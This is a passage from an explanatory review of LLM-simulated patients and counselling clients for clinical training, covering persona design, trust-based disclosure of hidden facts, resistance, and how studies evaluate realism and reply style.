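The physicians agreed that the man was calm, rating him 5.0 out of 5, but their ratings of the woman's anxiety ranged from 1 to 5. Three of the four found her the more realistic patient. Two said that the man's behaviour often broke the illusion, although his profile called for his short answers. He was also harder to talk to, but the physicians did not find him more instructive. Dollis and colleagues call this the "realism-verbosity paradox", and they suspect that a quiet patient without facial expressions or gestures seems like a machine. Ratings from four physicians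 are weak evidence, but text-only patients have no gestures at all, so a teacher who wants a reserved patient should check for the same problem.

The team also generated 500 consultations of six turns each, using five diseases, five personalities and a doctor with scripted lines. GPT-4o scored each of the 3,000 replies against the patient's own profile and against a wrong profile picked at random, which is a good way to test whether a persona is distinct.

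| Profile | Score for own profile, out of 5 | Score for a wrong profile, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extroverted and anxious | 4.65 | 2.21 |
| Extroverted and confident | 4.39 | 2.49 |
| Introverted and irritable | 3.04 | 3.08 |
| Introverted and distrustful | 1.92 | 3.18 |

The distrustful patients seemed to fit the wrong profiles better than their own. This is partly because two of the four wrong profiles used for comparison are also introverted and would fit any terse reply, but that doesn't explain the 1.92. Dollis and colleagues think terse replies leave too little room to express distrust. However, GPT-4o mini also scored poorly for distrust in PatientSim, where distrustful patients didn't have to be terse, so the model is probably part of the problem.

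Six turns are too few to show whether a persona lasts, since the clinicians who interviewed PatientSim's patients took about 18. The doctor's lines are also fixed, so the test doesn't measure how the patient responds to good or bad interviewing. And the distrustful profile is supposed to challenge the doctor's recommendations, but it can't if the doctor has made none by the sixth turn.

### Health literacy and memory in DischargeBench

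*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated patients to test AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions. The patients run on Llama 3.3 70B and have separate settings for personality, education, health literacy (the ability to understand medical information and act on it) and memory of past illnesses.

| Setting | Level | Behaviour in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | Low | Misreads labels and dosing intervals, nods instead of admitting confusion, relies on family to interpret instructions |
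| Health literacy | High | Understands written instructions, describes symptoms precisely, notices gaps in the plan |
| Memory | Poor | Forgets major events and current medicines, contradicts earlier answers without noticing |
| Memory | Partial | Remembers the main illnesses but not dates or doses, states guesses as facts |
| Memory | Accurate | Gives correct names and doses, says so when unsure |

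The nodding is useful for teaching because the patient will say yes to "Does that make sense?" even when she has misunderstood. Learners will discover the misunderstanding only if they ask her to repeat the instructions in her own words. With the poor-memory setting, a checker can treat contradictions about past illnesses as part of the character, but it still needs to be told which facts the patient may get wrong.

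Separate settings can conflict. In DischargeBench, highly conscientious patients are meant to recall their medicines and doses accurately, while patients with poor memory are meant to forget them. There are 64 conscientious patients, and about a third of all patients have poor memory. If the team assigned memory without regard to personality, about twenty patients received both instructions, and the model could follow only one.

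Two emergency physicians interviewed 48 of the patients and agreed, in at least 91% of ratings, that each setting matched its assigned level. Disagreement was highest for personality, at 8%.

Across 12,800 automated conversations, a supervising model checked every turn and could stop the session if the patient kept making mistakes. Including the few that reached the 100-turn limit, 16.9% of sessions with distrustful patients were cut short, compared with 10.0% for anxious patients and 2.2% for neutral ones. Jang and colleagues attribute the stopped sessions to the patient breaking character. But they also count uncooperative behaviour as a reason for stopping, so some distrustful patients may have been stopped for being uncooperative, as they were supposed to be.

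The patient's health literacy and memory settings made little difference to the failure rate. Settings that had no effect on the patient would give the same result, so this doesn't show that they worked.

### Too little effect, or a caricature

A persona can be too subtle to notice, as with GPT-4o mini's distrustful patients, or too exaggerated. One of PatientSim's general practitioners said an impatient simulated patient was upsettingly like someone seen in the emergency department the day before. But the doctors also complained that some simulated patients were so irritable that they disrupted the interview, and that real people in that state would probably have left. Practising on such a patient teaches a learner to put up with constant rudeness, whereas real irritation usually has a cause that the learner could find.

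The doctors gave low realism ratings to only five of the 108 dialogues. Four of these involved patients with basic English, three of whom also had poor memory. The doctors described the limited vocabulary as an unnatural tone and the memory lapses as inconsistent behaviour. The model may have followed its language and memory instructions faithfully and still produced patients the doctors found unrealistic.

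PatientSim's verbose patients show how an instruction can produce a caricature. They are allowed up to eight sentences per reply, and they averaged 7.9 with the clinicians. Other patients are allowed up to three, and the neutral ones averaged 2.6. The model seems to treat the limit as a target, although real talkative people sometimes answer with just "no".

Asking for moderation in general terms doesn't reliably help. PatientSim's prompt already warned against an exaggerated tone. It is probably better to write down what sets the behaviour off and how often it may occur. For a wary version of the grocery worker, the persona might read:

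> She is wary of doctors but answers questions about her cough directly. When the learner first asks about smoking, she asks why it matters and answers once she hears a reason. She challenges the learner at most twice in the interview and never insults them. Her wariness doesn't change the symptoms, dates or doses she reports.

*Beyond Prompt* (2026) argues that prompts are too coarse to give a patient a specific cognitive deficit at a chosen severity. Its method, StsPatient, uses contrasting examples to find a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to the deficit, then adds more or less of that pattern while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service don't usually provide.

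### Changing one setting at a time

A designer can check a persona by changing one setting and keeping everything else the same:

1. Choose a case file, a model and a fixed list of questions. Run the neutral patient several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.
2. Change one setting and run the same questions the same number of times.
3. Ask raters who don't know the settings to score personality, language, memory and confusion in every transcript. Only the score for the changed setting should move by more than chance.
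4. Compare the patient's statements with the case file, and list which facts came out in each version.

Fixed questions make the comparison fair, but a few live interviews are still needed because learners react to a difficult patient, who then reacts to them.

Kyung and colleagues ran this kind of test on PatientSim. They changed patients from normally alert to highly confused and left the other settings alone. The judge's score fell from 3.90 to 3.62 for personality, from 3.42 to 3.17 for language, and from 3.79 to 3.44 for memory. Two medical experts who talked to the confused patients also found the other traits very hard to make out. This is why PatientSim has only one highly confused persona. Dropping combinations that nobody can tell apart is sensible and reduces the amount of testing needed.

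Factual accuracy needs a separate check for each persona. PatientSim's contradiction rates come only from neutral patients with good memories, so they don't show how accurate the distrustful or forgetful ones are. Personality clearly affects what the doctor learns. The table shows how often the doctor's guesses included the correct diagnosis.

| Patient's personality | GPT-4o mini as doctor, five guesses | General practitioners, up to three guesses |
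|---|---|---|
| Overanxious | 94% | 88% |
| Neutral | 71% | 83% |
| Overly positive | 38% | 69% |

Each percentage covers only about eighteen patients, and the groups had different illnesses and histories, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But their direction makes sense, because overly positive patients have instructions to underreport their symptoms. Underreporting is useful in practice sessions, since real patients do it too. In an examination, however, a candidate who gets the overly positive version of a case faces a harder station than one who gets the anxious version.

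The author should therefore decide which facts a persona may distort. An overly positive grocery worker can call her cough "nothing much", but she shouldn't say it has lasted three weeks when it has lasted three months. The overanxious persona doesn't suit her if the learner is meant to discover her fear of cancer.

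## Controlling what the patient reveals and how it reacts to the learner

A learner asks the grocery worker what brings her in. She answers that she has had a dry cough for three months, has smoked for forty years, takes lisinopril for her blood pressure and is afraid she has cancer. Each statement fits her case file, but her answer leaves the learner little to ask. The learner hasn't practised choosing questions, and a teacher reading the transcript can't tell whether the learner would have asked about smoking.

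A patient that is too compliant does similar damage later in the interview. If the learner says, "It's worse at night, isn't it?" and the patient agrees just to be helpful, the learner records a false symptom and has no reason to suspect that the leading question prompted it. A patient that stays warm when the learner is rude teaches the learner that manner makes no difference.

In counselling, *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated clients who accept a therapist's new interpretation straight away and resolve their main difficulty within one session. Trainees who practise on them never have to recover when a client rejects a suggestion. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that even simulated clients who start out resistant often give in after a few turns, which makes weak counselling look like progress.

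### Facts offered and facts asked for

The simplest remedy is a disclosure rule that separates what the patient offers from what the learner has to ask for. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project that trains AI doctors and uses such rules for its patients, which are played by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The patient offers the main complaint and any worries, but gives medical history and medication details only when asked directly. Each reply stays under about 50 words, and if the doctor asks several questions at once, the patient answers only the first. In a sample interview, the doctor asks a patient whether she could be pregnant and, in the same turn, whether she has other long-term illnesses. She says there is no chance of pregnancy, and the doctor never returns to the other question.

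In some of these cases, the patient also holds back one decisive fact. The patient in the sample interview has swollen lips, and two weeks ago she started lisinopril, which can cause such swelling. She says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" until the doctor asks for its name or class. A general question like "Anything else I should know?" isn't enough. The case author also records which diagnoses a doctor would favour with and without the fact, so a teacher could show a learner who didn't ask how the answer would have changed the likely diagnoses.

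These rules are easy to implement and suit ordinary history-taking, but they depend only on what the doctor asks. A contemptuous doctor who asks for the drug's name gets it as readily as a kind one. The hidden fact is also in the model's prompt throughout, so the model can reveal it by accident.

### Vaguer answers

Patients also give too much away by being precise. *Think Like a Doctor* added a rule to PatientSim, the emergency-patient simulator, that makes patients describe current symptoms loosely in five respects:

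- where the symptom is
- what it feels like
- how long it has lasted
- how it began
- what makes it better or worse

Under this rule, the grocery worker would say she has had the cough "a while now", and the learner would have to ask how long that is. The team also told fluent patients to offer their own diagnosis instead of details, which may explain why physicians who read the interviews noticed patients doing this.

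Three physicians compared the original simulator with the vaguer one on the last patient reply in each of 41 interviews, without knowing which was which. They favored the vaguer reply in 19 cases and the original in 10, with no clear difference in 12. This is weak support for the vaguer simulator because the physicians hardly agreed with one another. The paper reports that at least two of the three agreed in 70% of cases, but three people choosing at random among three answers would do so about 78% of the time.

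Vagueness doesn't seem to make patients inaccurate. Annotators found that only 2 of 265 patient turns (0.75%) contradicted the profile. But physicians who read whole interviews noticed some symptoms emerging abruptly near the end. The rule specifies how vague the patient should be, but not what should make the patient clearer.

### Why a fixed "resistant" style fails

A designer can also tell the model that the patient is resistant. Patient-ψ, a simulated therapy client from 2024, offers styles of this kind, and PatientSim's distrustful personality works similarly. Sabour and colleagues object that such a client resists an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one. A learner who handles the conversation well sees no benefit and may conclude that no approach works.

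A single label also applies equally to every subject, but real clients may talk freely about poor sleep and avoid any mention of their childhood. The grocery worker could talk about her shifts and her cough but hide the symptom that frightens her most.

### Letting trust rise and fall

More elaborate systems therefore keep a state, a short record of the patient's trust, emotion or openness that the software updates each time the learner speaks. Suppose the author adds to the grocery worker's file that she has twice coughed up blood and is too scared to mention it. Her trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.3. An empathic reply adds 0.1, a dismissive one subtracts 0.15, and a plain question leaves it unchanged. Once trust reaches 0.6, she mentions the blood the next time the cough comes up. These numbers and the dialogue below are invented.

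| Learner says | Change | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| "What brings you in today?" | 0 | 0.30 |
| "Three months is a long time to put up with that." | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| "You really should have come sooner." | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| "Sorry, that was unfair. It's hard to find time when you work shifts." | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| "I can see this has been on your mind." | +0.10 | 0.45 |
| "It makes sense that you put it off if you were worried." | +0.10 | 0.55 |
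| "Whatever it is, we'll work out the next step together." | +0.10 | 0.65 |
| "Tell me a bit more about the cough." | 0 | 0.65 |

She now answers, "There was some blood. Twice." Without the remark about coming sooner, three empathic replies would have been enough. With it, the learner needed five. In general:

- empathic replies needed = (threshold − starting trust + trust lost) ÷ gain per reply, rounded up

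This sum is a quick way to check whether a threshold makes sense. If an interview has ten learner turns and six go on necessary medical questions, four remain for empathy, and trust can't rise above 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, the patient would never mention the blood, even to an excellent learner. With a threshold of 0.4, the patient would mention it after a single "I'm sorry to hear that."

A trust threshold has no effect if the patient's trust starts above it. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated psychiatric patients whose trust also runs from 0 to 1. One interviewer adapted its questions, while another worked passively through a list. Even with the passive interviewer, average trust rose by 0.23 to 0.85, so it must have started at about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.6, the average patient would have been ready to reveal everything before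 the first question.

Before using a case, its author should test it with three scripted learners, one kind, one neutral and one rude. If the patient reveals the same facts to all three, the trust score isn't affecting disclosure.

A threshold can also penalize a learner for asking the right question. Coughing up blood makes a diagnosis of lung cancer more likely, and every learner should ask a smoker with a long-standing cough about it. If the learner asks directly when trust is 0.5, a patient bound by the 0.6 rule will deny it, and the learner will reasonably rule it out. Two thresholds would be better, such as 0.6 for the patient to raise the subject herself and 0.35 for her to answer a direct question honestly.

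### PatientAct and the state-aware psychiatric patient

PatientAct, the simulator by Sabour and colleagues, gives each guarded fact its own trust threshold, which is low for trouble getting out of bed and high for a childhood rejection. The scale runs from 1 to 4 and comes from an earlier study of 212 real counselling sessions. Trust starts at 2.5 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange, so a fact with a threshold of 4 needs at least three large rises or six small ones.

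In the real sessions, trust rose often in small steps and fell less often in larger ones. PatientAct is meant to copy this, but it uses the same two step sizes for gains and losses. The asymmetry depends on how the model judges each exchange and on the client's attachment style, which is how someone typically relates to other people. Avoidant clients gain trust slowly and dislike being pushed, while anxious clients lose trust quickly when they feel rejected.

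Before each reply, the software goes through these steps:

1. Find the facts that relate to what the therapist has just said.
2. Pass on those whose threshold the client's trust has reached. For the others, warn the model if the subject is uncomfortable.
3. Choose an emotional reaction, such as feeling understood or scared, and its strength.
4. Choose a behaviour. If it is resistance, choose a form, such as saying little, changing the subject or becoming defensive.

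GPT-4o played clients with depression or anxiety in 15-turn sessions with one standard AI therapist. Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 of the sessions without knowing which system had produced them, and GPT-5.4 judged all 160. The researchers also removed parts of PatientAct one at a time. All scores are out of 5.

| Version | Pace of disclosure, people | Pace of disclosure, GPT-5.4 | Resistance, people | Resistance, GPT-5.4 |
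|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PatientAct | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 |
| Without trust thresholds | 3.22 | 4.33 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 4.38 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| Without the reaction and behaviour steps | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |

People clearly preferred the full system. Without trust thresholds, it scored below the much simpler Patient-ψ for pace of disclosure, so the thresholds appear to account for much of its advantage. On all four scales, GPT-5.4 preferred the version without the reaction and behaviour steps. A team that relied on an LLM judge would have removed these steps, even though people found them valuable.

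The experiment didn't test how clients react to a rude therapist, which is an important gap. The AI therapist had instructions not to push for a resolution, and it behaved the same way with every client. The ratings therefore show that clients opened up at a believable pace with a therapist who was patient.

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, a November 2026 paper on work in progress, describes a simulated patient whose trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when the clinician is neutral and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The patient can reveal a hidden fact only when trust is high enough and the conversation has met a separate condition, such as a question on the right subject. The paper contrasts this with Schlager and colleagues' HEXACO-based patients, which reveal more facts in response to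 repeated, targeted questions, whatever the clinician's manner.

The state also includes the patient's feeling and stance towards the clinician. A learning algorithm picks one of 672 combinations of feeling, stance, kind of reply and strength, favouring those that were rated well in similar moments. The paper describes plans to measure leaks of hidden facts and variety of behaviour, but reports no results yet.

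The model that writes this patient's replies is not given facts that are still locked. This is much safer than including them and instructing the model not to reveal them. But if the learner asks the grocery worker about blood while that fact is locked, the model may wrongly say no because it lacks that information. PatientAct's warning about uncomfortable subjects is a good solution because it prompts the model to hesitate without revealing why.

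### EmoPatient and ResistClient

*EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tracks emotion instead of trust. Its simulated patients have advanced cancer and are hearing bad news about their outlook. After each exchange, a second model rates the patient's emotional intensity and composure from 1 to 5, then sets targets for the next reply. A patient at the lowest level of composure speaks in fragments, while one at the highest calmly asks about next steps.

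The team compared EmoPatient with two versions of an adapted PatientSim, one unchanged and one with a fixed description of likely emotions added. Each of the three systems played 20 patients for 15 turns, and GPT-5-mini scored the conversations from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the score for emotional breakdown was 2.00 for the adapted PatientSim, 2.72 with the fixed description and 3.52 for EmoPatient. The scores for fear were 3.43, 3.92 and 4.08, respectively.

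These scores measure how strongly an emotion appears, not whether it suits the moment. A patient who broke down in every reply would get top marks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, EmoPatient averaged 4.71 for breakdown, so nearly all its patients must have been overwhelmed, although some people take bad news quietly. It scored 2.53 for mixed feelings, below the adapted PatientSim's 2.80. No clinician rated the conversations. The same AI physician gave the news each time, so the study can't show whether a kinder physician would calm the patient.

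*Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ResistClient, which writes out its reasoning before each reply. It considers the client's background, current state of mind and most fitting reaction, and doesn't keep a trust score. The team first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions, most of which they had rewritten to include resistance. They then trained it further on counsellors' ratings of its reasoning and replies.

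One test replayed counsellors' lines and checked whether the model resisted at the same points as the client in the reference session. Without the extra training, Qwen3-8B resisted often, but only 37% of its resistance came at those points, compared with 59% for GPT-5.1 and 70% for ResistClient. The test favours ResistClient because the reference sessions come from the collection used to train it. Even so, Qwen3-8B's low figure shows that a written instruction to resist can produce frequent but badly timed resistance.

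The team also ran full sessions with 50 client profiles, and professional counsellors rated them for realism. The PatientAct study includes the same three older simulators: Patient-ψ; AnnaAgent, which varies the client's emotions; and ConsistentMI, which the ResistClient team set to be unreceptive.

| Simulated client | Cooperative replies, ResistClient study | Realism out of 3, ResistClient study | Realism out of 5, PatientAct study |
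|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 88% | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 79% | 1.95 | 3.37 |
| ConsistentMI | 62% | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| ResistClient | 61% | 2.39 | not tested |
| PatientAct | not tested | not tested | 4.15 |

ConsistentMI and ResistClient cooperated about equally often, but the counsellors found ResistClient more realistic. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to ConsistentMI's repetitive refusals. This supports the case against a fixed style, because a client that is difficult as often as it should be can still be unconvincing.

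The two studies also rank the older simulators in opposite orders. The PatientAct raters judged whether the client seemed like a real person in therapy, while the ResistClient raters judged the balance of resistance and cooperation. The studies also used different languages and AI counsellors. Each new system beat its rivals in the study that introduced it, so these numbers aren't a good basis for a school to choose between PatientAct and ResistClient. Neither study gives a cooperation rate for real clients, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a simulator is good.

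### Patients who hide or exaggerate symptoms

Reluctance to talk is different from lying. In the grocery worker's original interview, she said of her cough that "nothing ever comes up". If her file now says she coughs up blood, that answer is a lie, and a fact-checker will count it as a contradiction unless the author marks it as intended. The author should also write her cover story, or the model may invent a different one each time.

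ResidencyRL, the project for training AI doctors, grades how hard it is to get the patient to reveal what she is hiding. At level 1, she admits the truth after one direct question. At level 3, she keeps deceiving the doctor over several turns, deflects direct questions and opens up only to persistent, empathetic probing. In one group of cases, the patient has an emergency but plays down the symptoms and resists advice to seek urgent care. The level stays fixed throughout, so every doctor faces the same difficulty. That would suit an examination, but it means the patient can't become more guarded after a careless remark.

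Zhang and colleagues cover patients who exaggerate as well as those who conceal. Real patients may exaggerate to support a disability claim or get a prescription, and may conceal symptoms out of shame. Each simulated patient can be honest about one topic and evasive about another. Empathy from the learner raises the patient's trust, and pressure raises a separate stress score. Under high stress, the patient answers more vaguely and contradicts itself more often.

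Raters with backgrounds in psychology or psychiatry gave these interviews 4.13 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.19 for interviews that GPT-5.2 wrote from the same profiles without the extra components. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The raters scored medical logic, accuracy, fluency and naturalness, but not how convincingly the patient hides symptoms. An LLM judge did rate defensiveness, and gave the new system 8.20 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for GPT-5.2 and 7.96 for real interview transcripts. Since people and LLM judges disagreed so much about PatientAct, that advantage needs checking with human raters.

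### Five kinds of flawed question

Most of these tests use competent interviewers, but learners ask bad questions. In *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (June 2026), Qu, Xu and colleagues tested how their simulated patients responded to five common faults in questioning. The questions and replies in this table are invented examples for the grocery worker.

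| Fault | Learner's question | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or ineffective | "How have things been, generally?" | "Busy. We're short-staffed at the store." |
| Too much jargon | "Any haemoptysis or orthopnoea?" | "Any what?" |
| Rigid use of a template | "Did you have rheumatic fever as a child?" | "No. What's that got to do with my cough?" |
| Leading | "It's worse at night, isn't it?" | "No, it's about the same all day." |
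| Lack of care | "Forty years of smoking? What did you expect?" | "I came here for help, not a telling-off." |

GPT-4 wrote three questions of each kind for dental cases. Five physicians judged whether the patient simply complied or reacted in character, for example with confusion, scepticism or an objection. The simulated patients ran on a five-part system in which one component assessed each question before another wrote the answer.

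Qu and colleagues found that the simulated patients had limited ability to recognize leading questions, and concluded that the system needs more work before it is ready for real students' questions. The version using Qwen3-32B had scored 39.67 out of 40 for role-playing with well-formed questions, so a near-perfect score on those doesn't predict how a patient will handle flawed ones. The test also used only three questions per fault, too few to give a reliable error rate.

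One of their leading questions presses a patient to agree that cold water made a toothache worse. In what seems to be the matching case record, the patient has no sensitivity to cold or heat. Agreement would therefore be a plain contradiction, and a fact-checker could catch it. Leading questions are more dangerous where the file is silent. If the grocery worker's file doesn't say whether her cough changes at night, a model that may fill gaps can agree without contradicting anything, and the learner's guess becomes a fact of the case. The author can add a rule such as:

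> If the learner suggests an answer, check it against the case file. If the file contradicts it, correct the learner. If the file doesn't cover it, say that you haven't noticed.

Real patients sometimes give in to leading questions, so a simulated patient who always objects isn't entirely realistic. Objecting is more useful for practice, though, because the learner finds out immediately that the question was a poor one. An author who wants a suggestible patient should specify which false suggestions the patient accepts, so that a teacher can point them out afterwards.

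### Learning to please the program

If a sympathetic phrase always adds 0.1 to the patient's trust, learners may learn to use such phrases just to raise the score. In the invented interview above, the learner could have said "That must be hard" several times without listening to any of the answers, and the grocery worker would still have mentioned the blood.

Qin and colleagues report something similar among AI counsellors. Their simulated clients resist when a counsellor touches on a sensitive belief in a way that confirms the client's fears. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 got the highest automatic scores with these clients, who cooperated in over 70% of turns. But the models mostly gave information and asked safe questions, which avoided the resistance instead of dealing with it. Students could avoid resistance in the same way, though they may not behave like these models.

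The software can also get the patient's reaction wrong. Experts who checked how these clients' emotions changed agreed with the simulator 74% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. If other systems are about as accurate, learners will get a misleading reaction in roughly one in every four or five turns.

Human standardized patients also follow instructions about when to open up, and students can learn to perform empathy for them too, but a person is better at noticing insincere phrases. Removing the trust score doesn't solve the problem, because then the patient reacts equally well to kindness and contempt. The objection is strongest against a simple points counter, and weaker when disclosure also depends on the learner following up something the patient has said and when different patients react differently to the same phrase, as PatientAct's do.

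For the grocery worker, the author could give no credit for a repeated phrase and require the learner to pick up on a hint, such as "I try not to look at the tissue." We don't know whether this makes anyone a better clinician. Sabour and colleagues say they didn't test whether more realistic clients improve therapists' training.

Learners also need to find out afterwards what they missed. In the state-aware psychiatric system, the software removes any fact the patient didn't reveal before passing the case to the feedback model, so the feedback can't mention it. A learner who never heard about the blood could get a good report and still believe that the grocery worker had only a dry cough. After the interview, a teacher should reveal the hidden facts and what the learner could have said to bring them out.

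## Making the replies sound like a patient's

Suppose the learner asks the grocery worker, "How long have you had the cough?" Her case file says three months. The replies below are invented examples. Each gives the right answer and adds no facts beyond those in the file, so a fact-checker would pass them all.

| Fault | Reply |
|---|---|
| Too long | "Three months. It's a dry cough, I've smoked for forty years, and I take lisinopril for my blood pressure." |
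| Too tidy | "The cough began three months ago. It is dry. It does not bring up any phlegm." |
| Too closely fitted to the question | "I have had the cough for three months." |
| Too clinical | "I have a three-month history of non-productive cough." |
| Too distressed | "Three months, and I'm terrified that it's cancer." |
| Repeated | "It's this cough. Three months now, and nothing ever comes up," exactly as in her opening answer |

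"Three months, about" would be enough. A real patient might give any one of the faulty replies, except perhaps the clinical one. But if the same fault runs through a whole interview, the learner gets no practice with people who mumble, misunderstand or leave things half said.

### Ten models compared with human players

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, the University of Texas at Dallas comparison, measured several of these faults. It used 21 interviews about respiratory illness, totalling 1,095 paired turns, in which a person played the patient. The researchers gave ten models the clinician's original lines one by one, so each model answered the same questions as the person had. They ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Besides the case file, the models received the ten latest messages and a running state covering the patient's symptoms, mood and disclosures. The software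 updated this state every four clinician turns.

Length varied most. The paper gives these averages:

| Who played the patient | Words per turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8 |
| Human players | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 41.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 89.7 |

The published prompt asks for conversational language but sets no length limit, so the table shows the models' default reply lengths, not how brief they can be. Newer models' replies weren't reliably shorter. GPT-4o, one of the older models, came close to the human players in length, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used three times as many words.

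The human players also produced 1.12 interjections per turn, such as "um", "oh" and "yeah". Every model produced fewer, from 0.48 for Mistral Small 24B to 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For most models, the gap is larger per word because their turns were longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 0.89 interjections per turn but only about one every 40 words, compared with one every 12 for the human players. The human players also reused the same few words more than any model did.

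To measure how closely replies fitted the questions, the researchers used software that converts each sentence into numbers representing its meaning, then compared the numbers for questions and replies. On one version of this measure, the human players scored 0.597 and the models 0.665 to 0.730. Every model also scored above the human players on a second version. An interview in the companion study, *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, may show why. When asked about ear pain or eye pain, the GPT-4o patient replies, "No, I haven't had any ear pain or eye pain," where most people would just say no. But a lower score isn't always better. On the second version, the model closest to the human players was Mixtral, whose 90-word replies were long enough to stray from the question.

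An automatic classifier labelled the emotion in each reply. It labelled 69.3% of the human replies neutral, and on average 18.3 percentage points fewer of the models' replies. Fear made up about 9.5% of the models' replies, compared with 2.6% of the human ones, and disgust and sadness were 6.9 and 5.3 points more common in the models' replies. These labels need some caution, because disgust was the human players' most common emotion after neutral, at 13.5%, which is odd for people calmly describing a cough. The classifier may have been reacting to talk of phlegm. If so, a model that says "No, I haven't noticed any blood in the sputum" will seem more upset to the classifier than a person who says "no".

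Temperature had a negligible effect on how closely the models matched the human players in meaning, and little effect on the models' grammar. Raising the temperature is therefore unlikely to fix an AI patient that sounds stiff.

No model was closest to the human players on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closest in meaning and in how often it repeated words, but its replies were longer than the players'. According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall, but the paper's list of models has Gemini 3 Flash instead, so a school that wants to copy the best result can't be sure which version to use.

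The human benchmark is limited because it came from people playing patients, who were resident doctors according to the companion study. A doctor playing a patient knows which details matter and may answer more briefly than a worried patient would. The researchers also didn't check their automatic measures against clinicians' judgements, or test clinical accuracy or learning. The results are good evidence that models differ in style, but they don't show that a simulated patient who scores close to the human players is good for teaching.

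### What people notice

Readers can miss these differences. In the companion study, 50 psychology undergraduates read 20 short dialogues, half of them with GPT-4o patients. Without help, they judged 68% of the AI dialogues to be human, compared with 78% of the human ones. With a hint that computers tend to be more formal and avoid "um", the share of AI dialogues judged human fell to 48%. But the students only read extracts, and people who conduct the interview themselves may notice more.

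How much repetition a rater finds depends heavily on what the rater counts. Two experts found inappropriate repetition in only 0.26% of the GPT-4o patients' turns. In the sample interview, the patient says in three replies in a row that there is more phlegm than before. Each reply is reasonable on its own because the scripted doctor kept asking about it, but a real patient would probably have sounded impatient by the third.

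In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play both sides of four children's-medicine scenarios from practice OSCEs, the timed station examinations used in medical schools. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a version the 2025 preprint dates to June 2023. Three consultants and three patient volunteers rated every conversation. The volunteers found the patient or parent authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, and the consultants in 6 of 12.

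Their comments describe several of the faults in the grocery worker's replies. When the doctor said it was good that Jack had been doing well, Jack's father answered that it was a relief that Jack had been doing well. The patients sometimes repeated the doctor's jargon, and a teenager who had harmed herself told the whole story in answer to the first question, without hesitating. Saggar and colleagues think the echoing would be milder with a human learner, since here two copies of the same model were agreeing with each other.

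Other faults appear when students ask their own questions. In BaHammam (2026), *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients*, 41 dental students in eight groups typed questions to two GPT-4o patients. The 16 interviews had median ratings of 4.5 out of 6 for authenticity but only 3 for coherence. In almost all of them, the patient accepted dental jargon. One patient denied having any "parafunctional habits" and, when the students checked, correctly explained that this meant grinding or clenching the teeth. The patients never asked what a question meant, even when it was a misspelled fragment. One group asked where the patient lived and got the answer "I haven't mentioned my place of residence." BaHammam was the only rater, and ratings repeated two weeks later agreed only moderately with the first ones, so the quoted replies are more informative than the scores.

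The studies seem to disagree about emotion. BaHammam found almost all replies emotionally flat unless students asked about feelings. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, also found models flat compared with real Chinese outpatients, whereas the Texas classifier detected too much fear and sadness. Both findings can be true because a reply can contain alarming words without telling the learner what the patient is worried about, as in "I've been having a lot of trouble with coughing and shortness of breath." The prompt also matters. Saggar and colleagues told their simulated patients to express emotion, and in 21 of 24 ratings, the raters agreed that they did.

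How much natural wording matters depends on the exercise. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, interviewed 12 medical students who had practised with human standardized patients, then asked them to design an AI one. The students cared less about natural dialogue than about whether the patient suited what they were practising. They wanted separate modes for examinations and everyday practice, and a choice of personalities and emotional reactions that they could replay. The researchers didn't build this patient, so the study shows what students ask for, not what helps them. Still, the students' priority makes sense, because stiff wording does little harm when a student is rehearsing the order of questions but can ruin practice in breaking bad news.

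### Patients who speak

Speaking to a simulated patient restores some of what is lost in typing. Emerson, Evanini and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM*, tested Amazon's Nova Sonic, a model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. Most earlier voice systems turn the learner's speech into text, which loses the learner's tone, then write a reply and read it aloud. Twenty third-year medical students interviewed up to four patients each, giving 75 usable conversations averaging about four and a half minutes.

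The students rated realism at 4.55 out of 7 and naturalness at 4.35. Several praised the patient's intonation. In the itemised survey answers, 8 of the 20 students (40%) had forgotten at least once that they were talking to an AI, and 15 (75%) found the experience less valuable than one with a human standardized patient. The paper's main text gives these figures as 50% and 65%.

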